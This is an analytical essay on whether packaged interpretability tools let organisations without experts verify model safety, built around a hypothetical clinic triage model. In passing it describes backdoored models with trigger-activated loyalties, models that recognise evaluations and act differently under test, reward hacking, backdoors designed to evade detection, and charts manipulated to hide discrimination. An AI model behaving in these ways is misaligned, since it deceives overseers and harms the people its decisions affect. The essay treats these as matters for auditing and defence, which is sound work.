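# Safety verification with packaged interpretability tools by organizations that have no experts to question them

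## What a packaged interpretability check is and who relies on it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, as opposed to testing only its outputs. Its most ambitious branch is mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes as the attempt to understand the computations behind a network's capabilities. For most of the field's short history, specialists did this work. Since 2026, companies have been able to buy packaged tools that run the methods for them and return finished findings, often using an AI agent to plan and run the experiments. It is disputed whether such findings make a deployed model safer or mainly make its owner more confident. The dispute matters most when the owner employs nobody who could tell whether a finding is sound.

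A hypothetical company handles patients' messages for a group of clinics. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the network so that anyone can run and alter it) and trains it further on its own records to sort incoming messages by urgency. The company's three engineers can train and run a model, but none of them has studied interpretability. The model does well on a few thousand old messages. The medical director still worries that it may rank patients who write in halting English as less urgent, and the old messages include too few such patients to tell. So the company subscribes to an interpretability tool, connects the model, and two days later receives a report with charts and a list of the concepts that influence the ranking. Fluency in English is not on the list, and someone now has to decide whether to switch the model on.

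From here on, "buyer" means an organization that relies on a packaged tool to judge a model it deploys and has no staff able to evaluate the tool. The "vendor" is the company that makes or runs the tool. The buyer wants assurance, meaning justified confidence that the model is safe enough for its use. False assurance is confidence that the evidence does not justify.

The clinic company could have collected more test messages instead. The usual argument for inspecting a model's internals is that output tests miss things. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT an extreme flatterer. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and the problem came to light only when users reported it. This is good evidence that output tests can fail, but weaker evidence for inspecting the internals, which might also have missed the flattery.

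### From the weights to the report

A packaged check starts with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the network computes. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* list weights, architecture and training data among the materials that a customer uploads or connects. A business that rents a closed model through an online service has no weights to connect, so these checks are mostly for open-weight models and models that a company trained itself. The clinic company has its model's weights, but its engineers may not think to ask whether the copy they connect is the copy that will run. They may later compress the model to save money, or add instructions and a document search, and an experienced researcher would want to repeat at least part of the study on the final version.

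The tool then runs inputs through the model and records activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each input. A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for each token, so somebody has to choose which inputs, layer and token to study. *Explaining AI agent decisions with the Kiji Inspector™*, from Dataiku, describes one vendor's choices. Kiji Inspector is for AI agents that choose among software tools, and it records activations at the single token where the model selects a tool. Another language model writes the inputs as pairs of requests that share a topic but require different tools. In one pair, the first request is for a product's latest version number and the second is to change that number. Dataiku recommends recording at layer 20 for one Nvidia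 model.

A specialist would want to know how the findings change at another layer, and whether the inputs cover the concern that prompted the check. If the clinic company's inputs contain no messages in halting English, no later step can show how the model handles them, but the report will look just as complete.

Raw activations are hard to read, because one number usually plays a part in many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that they take to stand for a concept, such as "medical advice". A common instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Write x for the list of activations at one token. In a typical design the autoencoder computes

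f = J(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where f holds the strength of each feature, x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features, and J sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b, c and the thresholds to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

as small as possible. The first term penalizes lost information, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. In its own experiments Dataiku gave f four times as many entries as x.

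The leftover, x − x̂, is the part of the model's activity that no feature describes, and it may matter for the behavior in question. An expert would check its size, and check it again after any further training, because an autoencoder fitted to the original model may fit the clinic company's altered version less well.

An expert might also reject the method itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence that made sparse autoencoders seem necessary, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells a tool that includes sparse autoencoders. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, takes a middle position in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Balsam says many concepts occupy several dimensions at once (the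 days of the week form a wheel), and an autoencoder that gives each feature a single dimension misses that shape. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind has turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems on which it can measure progress. Autoencoders can still be useful, but well-informed people disagree about which method to choose, and the clinic company gets the output of one method without knowing whether another would have produced a different list.

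A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained on activations to detect one property. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score on a task by cheating. An expert would ask about the probe's training examples. Suppose the clinic company orders a probe for halting English, and the examples of halting English happen to be shorter than the others. The probe may then detect short messages instead, and still score well on any test set with the same difference in length.

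An autoencoder produces numbered features, and a language model labels them, typically from passages in which the feature is strongly active. Dataiku adds a check called fuzzing, which measures whether a label predicts which tokens activate the feature. This should catch labels that sound right but are wrong, but it doesn't show how broad a label is. A feature labeled "informal writing" might respond to slang, missing punctuation and the grammar of a recent learner of English. A researcher would read the underlying passages and notice this, but the medical director would search the labels for the word "fluency" and miss the feature.

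A feature can correlate with a decision without causing it. To test whether it does cause it, researchers change the model's activations and see how its behavior changes, which is called steering. In the simplest form, they replace x with x + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α sets how much of it to add. They can also remove a feature by setting its strength to zero. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Balsam describes language models that consistently answered yes when asked whether a person who has had four drinks should drive home because everybody else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the error to a single neuron that tracked the number of drinks too weakly. Increasing the neuron's activation corrected the answer, and by Balsam's account nothing else changed.

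The six steps that Dataiku lists for Kiji Inspector include no intervention of this kind. They establish which features are statistically associated with a choice of tool, but Dataiku describes the result as showing which features "drove" the choice. A compliance officer probably would not notice this jump from association to cause, which an interpretability researcher would see at once.

In the more automated products, an interpretability agent takes over at this point or runs the process from the start. The agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments on another model's internals and writes up the results. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, Silico's agent starts from a research goal, spreads the work over many computers, monitors progress and returns results that the user can inspect. Its tools include probes, sparse autoencoders, causal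 analysis and data attribution, which traces a behavior back to training examples.

Running these experiments requires a sense of when a result is odd. Balsam recalls that in an earlier Goodfire demonstration, too little steering did nothing and too much produced gibberish. So when the agent turns a feature up and the ranking of messages doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant or the amount of steering may be wrong. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, from October 2025, reported that agents lacked this tacit expertise and tended to be optimistic. Some accepted a "miraculous" accuracy of 100 percent that came from a bug. The paper called human verification the main bottleneck in scaling up such experiments, which shows that people were supplying judgment the agents lacked. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and how often current ones go wrong needs to be measured.

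Finally, the agent writes the report. A specialist reading it will want to know what the agent tried and dropped, how many runs failed, and whether the main finding can be reproduced. Balsam says that Silico lets users open the code behind a result and examine the layers beneath it. This is a safeguard for engineers who know what to look for.

### Three products

Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024, introduced Silico in April 2026. On the product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, the company calls the agent a "model neuroscientist" and offers to run a "health check" on the customer's model for undertraining, information bottlenecks, feature collapse "and other pathologies". A developer building a model from scratch would be glad to hear of these training defects early, but a model can have none of them and still push patients with poor English down the queue. A buyer who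 orders the health check because of its name may therefore get a test for problems it wasn't asking about. Elsewhere on the page, Goodfire also promises to show when predictions rest on spurious correlations and to diagnose failures before they happen in production, which is closer to what the clinic company needs.

The Cognitive Revolution gives the price as $1,000 per month per seat for enterprise customers. Engagements with Goodfire's own researchers working alongside the customer can cost seven figures. The subscription includes credits that, Balsam says, pay for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and customers who bring their own computers pay nothing extra for computing. That is enough experiments to investigate a question, but it leaves less room to repeat each one under different settings, as a cautious researcher would do to check whether the first answer was luck.

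Goodfire says it has built the missing judgment into the product. Balsam says its researchers wrote every skill and prompt by hand, and that users consistently report that Silico has better "research taste" than other tools. That may well be true, but the comparison currently rests on users' reports, and Balsam hopes to find ways to make it more quantitative. The terms of use provide the platform "as is", with no warranty that its results are accurate or complete, and cap Goodfire's liability at the fees of the previous twelve months. Much of this wording is standard for software and is little evidence of quality either way, but it determines who bears the loss if the clinic company relies on a wrong report.

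Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, released Kiji Inspector as free, open-source software in March 2026. It includes trained autoencoders for several versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models and, experimentally, for one of Google's Gemma models. A company with a different model has to train its own autoencoders, and Dataiku ran its experiments on four high-end Nvidia processors. In the launch announcement, Dataiku (2026) marketed the tool to regulated and high-stakes businesses and promised explanations that teams can "understand, trace, validate, and trust". A manager at the energy technology company SLB added that validated workflows and clear governance give teams the confidence to deploy, which is presented as a benefit in itself.

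*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a chatbot from Guide Labs that runs on the company's own model, Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained from the outset to work through concepts that people can understand. The user sees, beside each answer, the concepts behind it and the passages of training data that most resemble it, and can turn concepts up or down. Clarity does not examine a model the customer already has, so the clinic company would have to replace its model with Steerling. Guide Labs thinks customers should want to, and warns on its team page that explanations of models built without regard for interpretability can "actively mislead". Guide Labs competes with the vendors who sell such explanations, so its warning should be read with some caution, but it is striking that one vendor in this small market disputes the approach that others sell.

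The launch post also gives an example of moving from a finding to confidence in a model. Plant and Guo ask the model to describe a computer scientist, and it describes a man. They suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description is gender-neutral. They conclude that "we can be more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process." The demonstration covers one prompt and involves no applicants, résumés or hiring decisions. A model can avoid "he" in a description and still score women's applications lower. Someone who has worked on bias testing would see this gap immediately, but the post is addressed to people who may not have that experience.

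### Who uses them

When Silico appeared in April 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, thinks agents can now do interpretability work that humans used to do. The researcher Leonard Bereska told the magazine that the tool is valuable because its users don't have to hire interpretability researchers. This is a fair description of the economic benefit, but it also means that a company can end up with findings that none of its staff can check.

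Many current users are nothing like the clinic company. Verdantix, a research firm, describes Silico's users as AI research teams in life sciences, robotics and language modeling. Balsam mentions customers including Baseten, which is using the tool to make models run more efficiently, and Prime Intellect, which is automating part of the training process. Leading laboratories have also shown interest. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while the company's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches.

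Expertise is a matter of degree. An engineer who fine-tunes models professionally will spot a broken script or a test set that overlaps with the training data, but may not know whether an autoencoder's reconstruction error is too large. Balsam aims to make users feel like a professor with a hundred graduate students, and says that more skilled operators get more out of agents. A professor, however, has usually done the students' kind of work for years before supervising it, while the clinic company's engineers would be supervising work in a field they never studied.

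It is harder to say how common such buyers are. Hannes Hapke, who directs the Dataiku office that built Kiji Inspector, says in the announcement that most enterprises "still lack structural visibility" into how their AI systems reason. Hapke gives no figure, and lacking visibility is different from lacking staff who could judge a report. The price is a better clue to where the market is heading. A seat costs $12,000 a year, far less than a specialist's salary, and companies without a specialist have the most to gain from that difference.

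### What a clean report is worth

The clinic company's report mentions no problem. How much that should reassure anyone depends on the check's sensitivity, which is the share of real faults it finds, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models in which it reports a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100 models like this one have the fault, and that the check has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. It will flag 6 of the 10 faulty models and 9 of the 90 sound ones. That leaves 85 clean reports, 4 of them wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to just under 5. With a sensitivity of 20 percent, there would be 89 clean reports, 8 of them wrong, and the chance of a fault would still be 9 percent. The company would then have paid for a check that told it almost nothing, though the report could be worded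 identically in both cases.

The way to learn these numbers is to run a known-answer test, which means trying the tool on cases where the tester already knows the answer, such as models with a planted fault. The clinic company could in principle run a crude version by training a second copy of its model to mark down messages in halting English, submitting it, and seeing whether the report changes. Its engineers have the skills to do this, but they would have to think of it, pay for the extra experiments, and know that an obvious planted fault is easier to find than one that arose by accident.

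They would also have to want to question the tool's report. People who work with machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to stop looking for problems once the machine reports none. The medical director's worry came from knowing the patients, and a clean report gives everyone a reason to drop it. Engineers who can at first question some of the tool's output may also lose that skill after a year of accepting its reports, an effect called deskilling.

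## The view that packaged tools raise assurance

Supporters of packaged tools can admit that a clean report may be wrong and still advise the clinic company to buy a tool. Without one, the company has a few thousand old messages and cannot see what happens inside its model. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 interview, Goodfire's Eric Ho asks why anyone would pass up the extra signal from looking inside. Ho compares AI to a new drug, whose manufacturer can study what it does in cells as well as how people respond in a clinical trial. Goodfire calls treating models as black boxes "an unnecessary handicap".

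Ho worries in particular about fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, as the clinic company did. Researchers fine-tuned a model only on insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and talk of enslaving humanity. Tests of its coding alone would have missed this, and the clinic company tests its model only on sorting messages. But the researchers found the problem in the model's answers, so the example is better evidence that fine-tuning has surprising effects than that inspecting the internals would catch them.

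On this view, even a poor check has some value. The weaker tool in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 20 percent, flags 2 of the 10 faulty models and 9 of the 90 sound ones, so a flag raises the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 18 percent. Two companies with faulty models get a warning they would otherwise have missed, and they can follow it up without knowing interpretability. If the report lists "informal writing" as an influence on urgency, the clinic company's engineers can take fifty urgent messages, write a formal and an informal version of each, and compare the rankings. This may be the best use of a packaged tool by a buyer without experts, because a finding can be worth testing even if it turns out to be wrong.

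The argument assumes that the company still does everything it would have done without the tool. Drug companies study biochemistry in addition to running trials, and no regulator would let them skip the trials. If the clinic company stops collecting test messages because the tool's report is clean, it has replaced one check with another and may be worse off.

There is some evidence that untrained people can ask good questions about a model's internals. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) taught thirteen philosophy graduate students the logit lens, a method that shows the words that a model's intermediate layers come closest to. None of the students had a background in machine-learning research, but nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behavior. One student typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in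 several intermediate layers before the model produced something else. The student could not see how to draw a firm conclusion about the model in general from this result. Other students could also pose a question and write a single prompt, but struggled to design experiments that would generalize.

An interpretability agent is designed to do this part of the work. But the students knew they had not established anything, while a reader who receives finished conclusions may not notice that gap. Lincroft and colleagues later gave 61 non-experts either an easier, browser-based version or an established teaching tool. Of the 32 people using the browser-based version, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 using the teaching tool. Convenience seems to encourage more questions, but the comparison of how much people learned was inconclusive, so it may not improve understanding.

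### Instruments and prices

People rely on many instruments that they could not build. *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Pulmonary Embolism* (Reyes and Abe, 2026) describes a CT scan of the lung's arteries as the standard way to find a blood clot in the lung. A family doctor who orders one probably could not explain how the scanner turns X-rays into a picture. The doctor can trust it because other people have compared many scans with what was really wrong with the patients, and because technicians calibrate the machine and a radiologist reads the image. Supporters can fairly conclude that the clinic company's ignorance of autoencoders does not by itself rule out trusting the tool. But the comparison holds only if somebody has measured how often the tool is wrong, and the clinic company has no expert to interpret the results as a radiologist would interpret a scan.

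In the Sequoia interview, the investor Roelof Botha points out that people used medicines effectively before they understood the chemistry. Ho replies that steam engines also worked before anyone understood thermodynamics, and that some of them blew up. Ho was arguing for looking inside AI models, but the argument applies equally to the interpretability tool used to inspect them.

Dan Balsam of Goodfire told The Cognitive Revolution that no human will ever hold a whole large model in mind at once, but that a swarm of agents can divide the problem, gather evidence and test it before passing a result upward. If he is right, experts need instruments too, and their advantage over the clinic company is smaller than it looks. They still have the important advantage of being able to pick any single step and check it.

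The cost argument for packaged tools is that, without them, most companies would realistically do no inspection at all. A seat for Silico costs $12,000 a year, about a hundredth of the price of an engagement staffed by Goodfire's researchers. Specialists are also scarce. The Information reported that even OpenAI, which has its own interpretability team, held talks with Goodfire.

A cheap check can do more good in total than a better, more expensive one. Suppose, with invented figures, that specialists find 9 in 10 faults and a packaged tool finds 4 in 10, and that $1.2 million pays for specialists to examine one model or for the tool to examine a hundred. If 10 of the hundred models have a fault, the tool would find about 4 of them, while specialists examining one model picked at random would have a 9 percent chance of finding a fault. This leaves out the harm from false alarms and from any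 precautions companies drop after a clean report, but the gap is wide enough that the tool would still do more good even with a good deal of both.

The clinic company could instead spend $12,000 on collecting several hundred messages in halting English. That would test the medical director's worry directly, without relying on an autoencoder. The case for buying the tool is stronger when nobody has a specific fault in mind, because they can't collect test messages for a fault they haven't thought of.

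### The reader who knows the subject

On one view, the medical director's knowledge of medicine and of the patients is what a reader of the report needs. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford turns that idea into a research agenda in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026). Barez proposes a system in which doctors, lawyers or engineers question a model in ordinary language, receive explanations in the terms of their own field, and order corrections, all "without needing to understand how AI systems work internally". Barez says this is a proposal and "not a finished system", and the agenda describes planned experiments but reports no results.

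Two other AI systems would support the conversation. The first, an investigator model, reads the activations of the model under study and answers questions about them. To train it, researchers give the model under study inputs with a known property, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter, record the activations, and teach the investigator to identify which persona the model has adopted. The second, an interpretability agent, turns the expert's requests into experiments and edits.

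In one of Barez's illustrations, a doctor asks which biological factors influenced a surgery recommendation. The answer lists the patient's heart condition and age, but also hair color. The doctor says hair color should not matter, and the agent adjusts the model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair color influences the decision. A specialist would worry that this edit could make the investigator answer "no" while the model still uses hair color. Barez also plans to test edited models on varied patients and to look for substitutes, such as date of birth in place of age. Those tests of behavior would be more convincing than asking the same investigator again.

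Barez's standard is that "a good explanation makes errors visible" to experts. This is demanding, because a vendor could keep every promise of transparency and still not meet it. To test an explanation, researchers would plant errors in a model's predictions and count how many the experts catch with the explanation, without it, and with the model's own account of its reasoning. They would also count how often the explanation leads experts to reject a correct prediction. Asking experts whether they are satisfied is not enough, because Barez expects that they may praise explanations that did not help them.

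*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly proposes that domain experts can help validate a model's reasoning if the explanations refer to features of their field. It cites a system that extracts clinical data by combining GPT-4 with explicit rules, and says radiologists could use the system confidently because it was transparent. However, Barez does not use confidence as the measure, and rules written by people are easier to read than activations.

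*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) describes a closer case outside medicine, in which models classify network traffic. Network experts compare the patterns a model has learned with what they know about protocols and applications, and pick out the misleading ones. The paper describes explanations as an interface between these analysts and machine-learning developers, so the analysts have developers to ask. The clinic company's engineers could fill part of the developers' role.

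### Two patients

Barez's first detailed example concerns a patient with fatigue. The model gives iron deficiency as a likely cause, with the explanation that the condition is common in the patient's age group and fits the other symptoms. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a small group in which iron deficiency looks different, or in which another illness is more likely. Because the explanation exposes the assumption, the doctor can reject it and ask for a permanent correction that covers similar patients. The doctor can do this without knowing anything about activations, but must know a fact about the patient that the explanation lacks.

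In the second example, a patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection and antibiotics. The imagined explanation is that the model put too much weight on the link between coughing and infection, while its features for air travel and jet lag stayed inactive. The explanation's conclusion is that the model overlooked jet lag, a "more rational and probable alternative".

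A doctor would probably disagree, because jet lag causes tiredness and poor sleep but doesn't explain a cough or breathlessness. Long flights raise the risk of blood clots, and Reyes and Abe list unexplained shortness of breath and cough among the most common signs of a clot in the lung. TravelHealthPro's *Venous thromboembolism* gives sudden shortness of breath as the most common sign.

Such clots are rare. Reyes and Abe cite two studies of flights longer than four hours, which put the risk of a clot in the legs or lungs at 1 in 4,656 and 1 in 6,000 per passenger per flight. So the model's prediction of an infection may well be right. But those figures describe all travelers, and this one already has symptoms of a condition that can kill. A doctor would probably want to rule out a clot, perhaps with the CT scan.

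The explanation may still contain a valuable finding, that the model did not account for the flight. A doctor can keep that finding and reject the conclusion about jet lag. A reader without medical training would probably accept both, because it is easy to believe that the model raised a false alarm by missing a harmless cause. Barez adds that the system could, on request, steer the relevant features to improve the model's answers to similar questions. A lay reader who made that request could end up with a model that reassures breathless travelers. Barez is an AI researcher, and the example was published in this form, which suggests how easily intelligent people outside medicine can miss the problem.

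The argument from domain expertise therefore requires a reader who, besides understanding the explanation, can think of a possibility that neither the model nor the explanation mentions and is willing to overrule both. For clinical questions, the medical director can do this. If the report stated plainly that messages with grammatical mistakes rank lower, the director would recognize the fault at once, while an engineer might take the mistakes for a sensible sign that the message was casual. A company that relies on this argument needs to give the report to someone with the relevant expertise.

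### Faults that medical knowledge does not reveal

The model the clinic company downloaded could have a hidden loyalty: someone may have trained it to favor patients who ask for one manufacturer's drug, but only when a rare phrase appears in the message. It would sort ordinary messages as a good nurse would, and a doctor who read a truthful explanation of those decisions would find nothing to correct. Or the model could recognize test messages and handle them more carefully than real ones. The doctor in Barez's opening scenario starts with a feeling that the answer is wrong, but in these cases the director has no reason to ask about the answers because every one the director sees looks right.

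The best reply is that the vendor and the doctor can divide the work. Loyalties and cheating take much the same form in a bank as in a clinic, so specialists at the vendor could learn to detect them once and build the detectors into a product for everybody. The doctor would supply the knowledge of patients that the vendor lacks. Readers need no special training to care about such a fault once the tool has found it, since any manager would be alarmed to learn that a model behaves differently under test.

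Barez's planned evaluations fit this reply. In one, researchers plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off, in a model. The system has to detect that something is wrong without being told what to look for, produce an explanation that would alert a human reviewer, and remove the backdoor without damaging the rest of the model. Another uses models trained to conceal a secret when questioned directly. Both are the right tasks to set, but they are goals the system has not yet met.

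One recent method already produces findings that non-experts can read. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which use two language models. The first turns an activation h into text, and the second uses only that text to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so text that leaves out something important should increase the error. Auditors who used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found that the model sometimes recognized an evaluation without saying so, a finding that a manager could understand without knowing what a feature is.

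However, the rebuilt activations capture only 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals, and the texts include false claims about the model's input, which more training does not make less frequent. The clinic company could catch a false claim about a patient's message by reading the message, but it has no similar way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, or to tell whether the method has missed such a suspicion.

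Barez offers a partial remedy. Because researchers choose the investigator's training examples, they can say which concepts it should detect reliably and which it might miss. A vendor could give buyers that list, and a clean result on hidden loyalties would be much stronger evidence if the training had included similar loyalties. Barez also concedes that an adversary who knows the detection methods might design a backdoor to evade them, and that users who don't understand the system's limits may become falsely confident. The reply must therefore rely on the argument from instruments, and the medical director, who can overrule the tool about a diagnosis, would have to trust the vendor about a backdoor.

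## The view that they create false assurance

Critics of packaged tools think the medical director's position is dangerous because a clean report can lead the company to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Fei Huang, who studies insurance risk at UNSW Sydney, and Giles Hooker, a statistician at the Wharton School, wrote *When AI Transparency Backfires* (2026) for business leaders. They warn that apparent transparency can provide "reassurance without providing protection".

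### How a chart can hide discrimination

The article draws on an experiment that Xin, Hooker and Huang described in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024). It concerns partial dependence plots, charts that insurers use to show how a model's predictions vary with one input. To draw the chart for age, software sets the age in every customer's record to 20, runs the model on all the records and averages the predictions. It then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. In symbols, the height of the line at age v is

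PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, everything else about customer i),

where f is the model and the sum runs over all n customers. A flat line seems to show that the model ignores age.

Setting everyone's age to 20 creates impossible customers, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of driving experience. Xin and colleagues trained a classifier to detect these unrealistic records. Their altered model keeps its original prediction for realistic records and gives unrealistic ones whatever number will flatten the chart. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts 0.20 claims a year for realistic 20-year-olds, the average for all customers is 0.10, and 80 percent of the records become unrealistic when the age is set to 20. The altered model must then predict 0.075 claims for the unrealistic records, because 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.10. The chart shows an average risk at age 20, although real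 20-year-olds still get the same high prediction as before.

Xin and colleagues tried this on about 100,000 French car-insurance records and a much smaller set of Florida offender records used in research on predicting reoffending. They made the models look neutral on age and, in the Florida data, on race, while keeping nearly all the original predictions. The trick also worked on simulated data in which the inputs were only weakly correlated.

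This shows what a dishonest builder can do to an auditor who isn't allowed to read the code. The clinic company isn't trying to deceive itself, and partial dependence plots don't examine a model's activations, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a tool like Silico is wrong. Huang and Hooker add that interpretability tools can mislead "without any intent to mislead". Xin and colleagues also describe a simpler weakness of the plots that better supports this point. A flat average can hide opposite effects in different groups. If the clinic company's model ranked halting English as less urgent in young patients and more urgent in old ones, the average effect might be close to zero even though nobody had cheated. Any tool that averages over all its inputs could miss opposite effects like these.

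An expert could catch the manipulation by plotting a separate line for every customer. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles hides most of the evidence, though it looks like a sensible way to simplify the chart. Huang and Hooker therefore advise leaders to ask what a tool measures, to compare the model's decisions for real groups of customers, to treat the tool's charts as signals and not proof, and to have staff or advisers who can challenge them. The clinic company could compare decisions for real groups without knowing anything about interpretability. But it would have to hire somebody to challenge the tool, and it subscribed largely to avoid that expense.

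### Why "none found" is weak evidence

Interpretability researchers share this worry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, suggests that false confidence may be interpretability's most insidious risk. Its lead author, Fazl Barez, also wants doctors to be able to question and correct models. In one of the survey's hypothetical examples, a team searches 30 percent of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception (a group of connected parts that together produce the behavior), but there could be one in the other 70 percent.

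Barez and colleagues want such a team to say exactly where it looked, for example among the connections that scored in the top tenth for influence on the output. This would be more honest than saying no deception circuit exists, but it would be of little help to the medical director, who would still need to know how often dangerous circuits fall outside the top tenth.

A sparse autoencoder may also reconstruct a model's activations well without computing anything the way the model does, so the model may respond to fluency in English even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that interpretability might similarly detect deception without being able to "certify a lack thereof". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) considered using an exhaustive analysis of a model's internals as the last check before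 deployment, and judged the field "very far" from the confidence this would require. Methods have improved since then, but the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still advises against treating such an analysis as sufficient.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that an explanation can create a second problem of trust, because the user must also trust the explanation. Shen would rather collect evidence of how the model behaves on the inputs that matter, but concedes that interpretability can help when people can't specify in advance what they want from a model, which is also where the supporters' case is strongest.

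A clean result can still be useful evidence, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate its strength. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, studies tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Kaur compares how likely a clean result would be from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one. Suppose that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5 percent. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the dangerous one fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result only lowers the odds to 77 percent of their earlier value. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence against a rare fault than against a common one.

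### What the company does next

A weak clean report would do little harm if it changed nobody's behavior, but the critics' larger concern is that it leads people to drop other checks. For example, the clinic company might have planned to have a nurse reread two hundred low-ranked messages every week. After a clean report, it could easily decide to cut the nurse's time.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes organizations that keep "nominal human oversight" while losing the ability to examine the machine's recommendations. It uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported results into polished documents that no longer show the uncertainty. For example, an interpretability agent's log might contain six inconclusive experiments, its report one chart, and the board's summary one reassuring sentence. Experience may not correct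 the mistake, because people rely on the system more after each uneventful week, and serious failures are too rare to reverse this. The argument is plausible and has some support from experiments on over-trust, but the paper offers a framework and does not measure how often companies behave this way.

The loss can also extend beyond one company. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful", because internal audits easily become safety-washing and industry-led audits undermine other efforts. If hospitals accepted a vendor's clean report from their suppliers, fewer of them would pay for an independent audit.

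A tool that examines the model can't replace checks on the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents an objection to relying on tests of a model's capabilities, which is that results for one version don't automatically apply to the next and don't show whether the organization will keep up its oversight when money is tight. The clinic company will probably retrain its model within months, and unless someone is assigned to repeat the check, the old report will stay on file as if it described the new model.

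A company may also use the model for more work, or for riskier work. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) warns that explanations can create false trust, and that companies may then deploy faulty models or use AI where people should decide, as in policing. This warning is a remark about possible consequences, not a finding of the study. The clinic company, for example, might plan to start with two clinics and a nurse confirming every ranking, then start with twenty clinics and no nurse after receiving the clean report.

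The last criticism is that a report protects managers. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes how passing a fairness audit makes a system look legitimate and satisfies the lawyers, regardless of how it affects the people it judges. Similarly, a medical director with a report that found no problems can tell the board that the company had the model examined.

Whether this protection would last is less clear. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, the data scientist Christian Debes says that executives rely on vendors' assurances because they often have no alternative, but that "I trusted the vendor" has never been a great defense. Huang and Hooker similarly expect extensive documentation to offer limited protection once real decisions turn out to be biased. But the incentive exists as long as the report protects the manager inside the company,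 or the manager believes that it will. A manager who mainly wants protection from blame has no reason to pay for a more sensitive tool, because a tool that never finds anything would provide more protection.

### An illustrative calculation

It is possible to work out how large these effects must be before a tool does more harm than good. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious fault, s the tool's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. Dividing the wrong clean reports by all the clean reports, as in the earlier example, gives the chance of a fault after a clean report:

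p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The two values of s used here come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent tried to identify behaviors planted in models. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with its most successful tool. Both methods work through prompts rather than activations, so the figures are stand-ins for those of a packaged interpretability tool. The values of p and f, 10 percent each, are assumptions.

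When s is 35.5 percent, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 7.4 percent. When s is 58 percent, it lowers the chance to 4.9 percent. In Kaur's terms, a clean report multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is 0.72 for the weaker tool and 0.47 for the stronger one. A clean report from the weaker tool is only slightly stronger evidence against a fault than 520 harmless answers are against Kaur's one-in-a-thousand harm.

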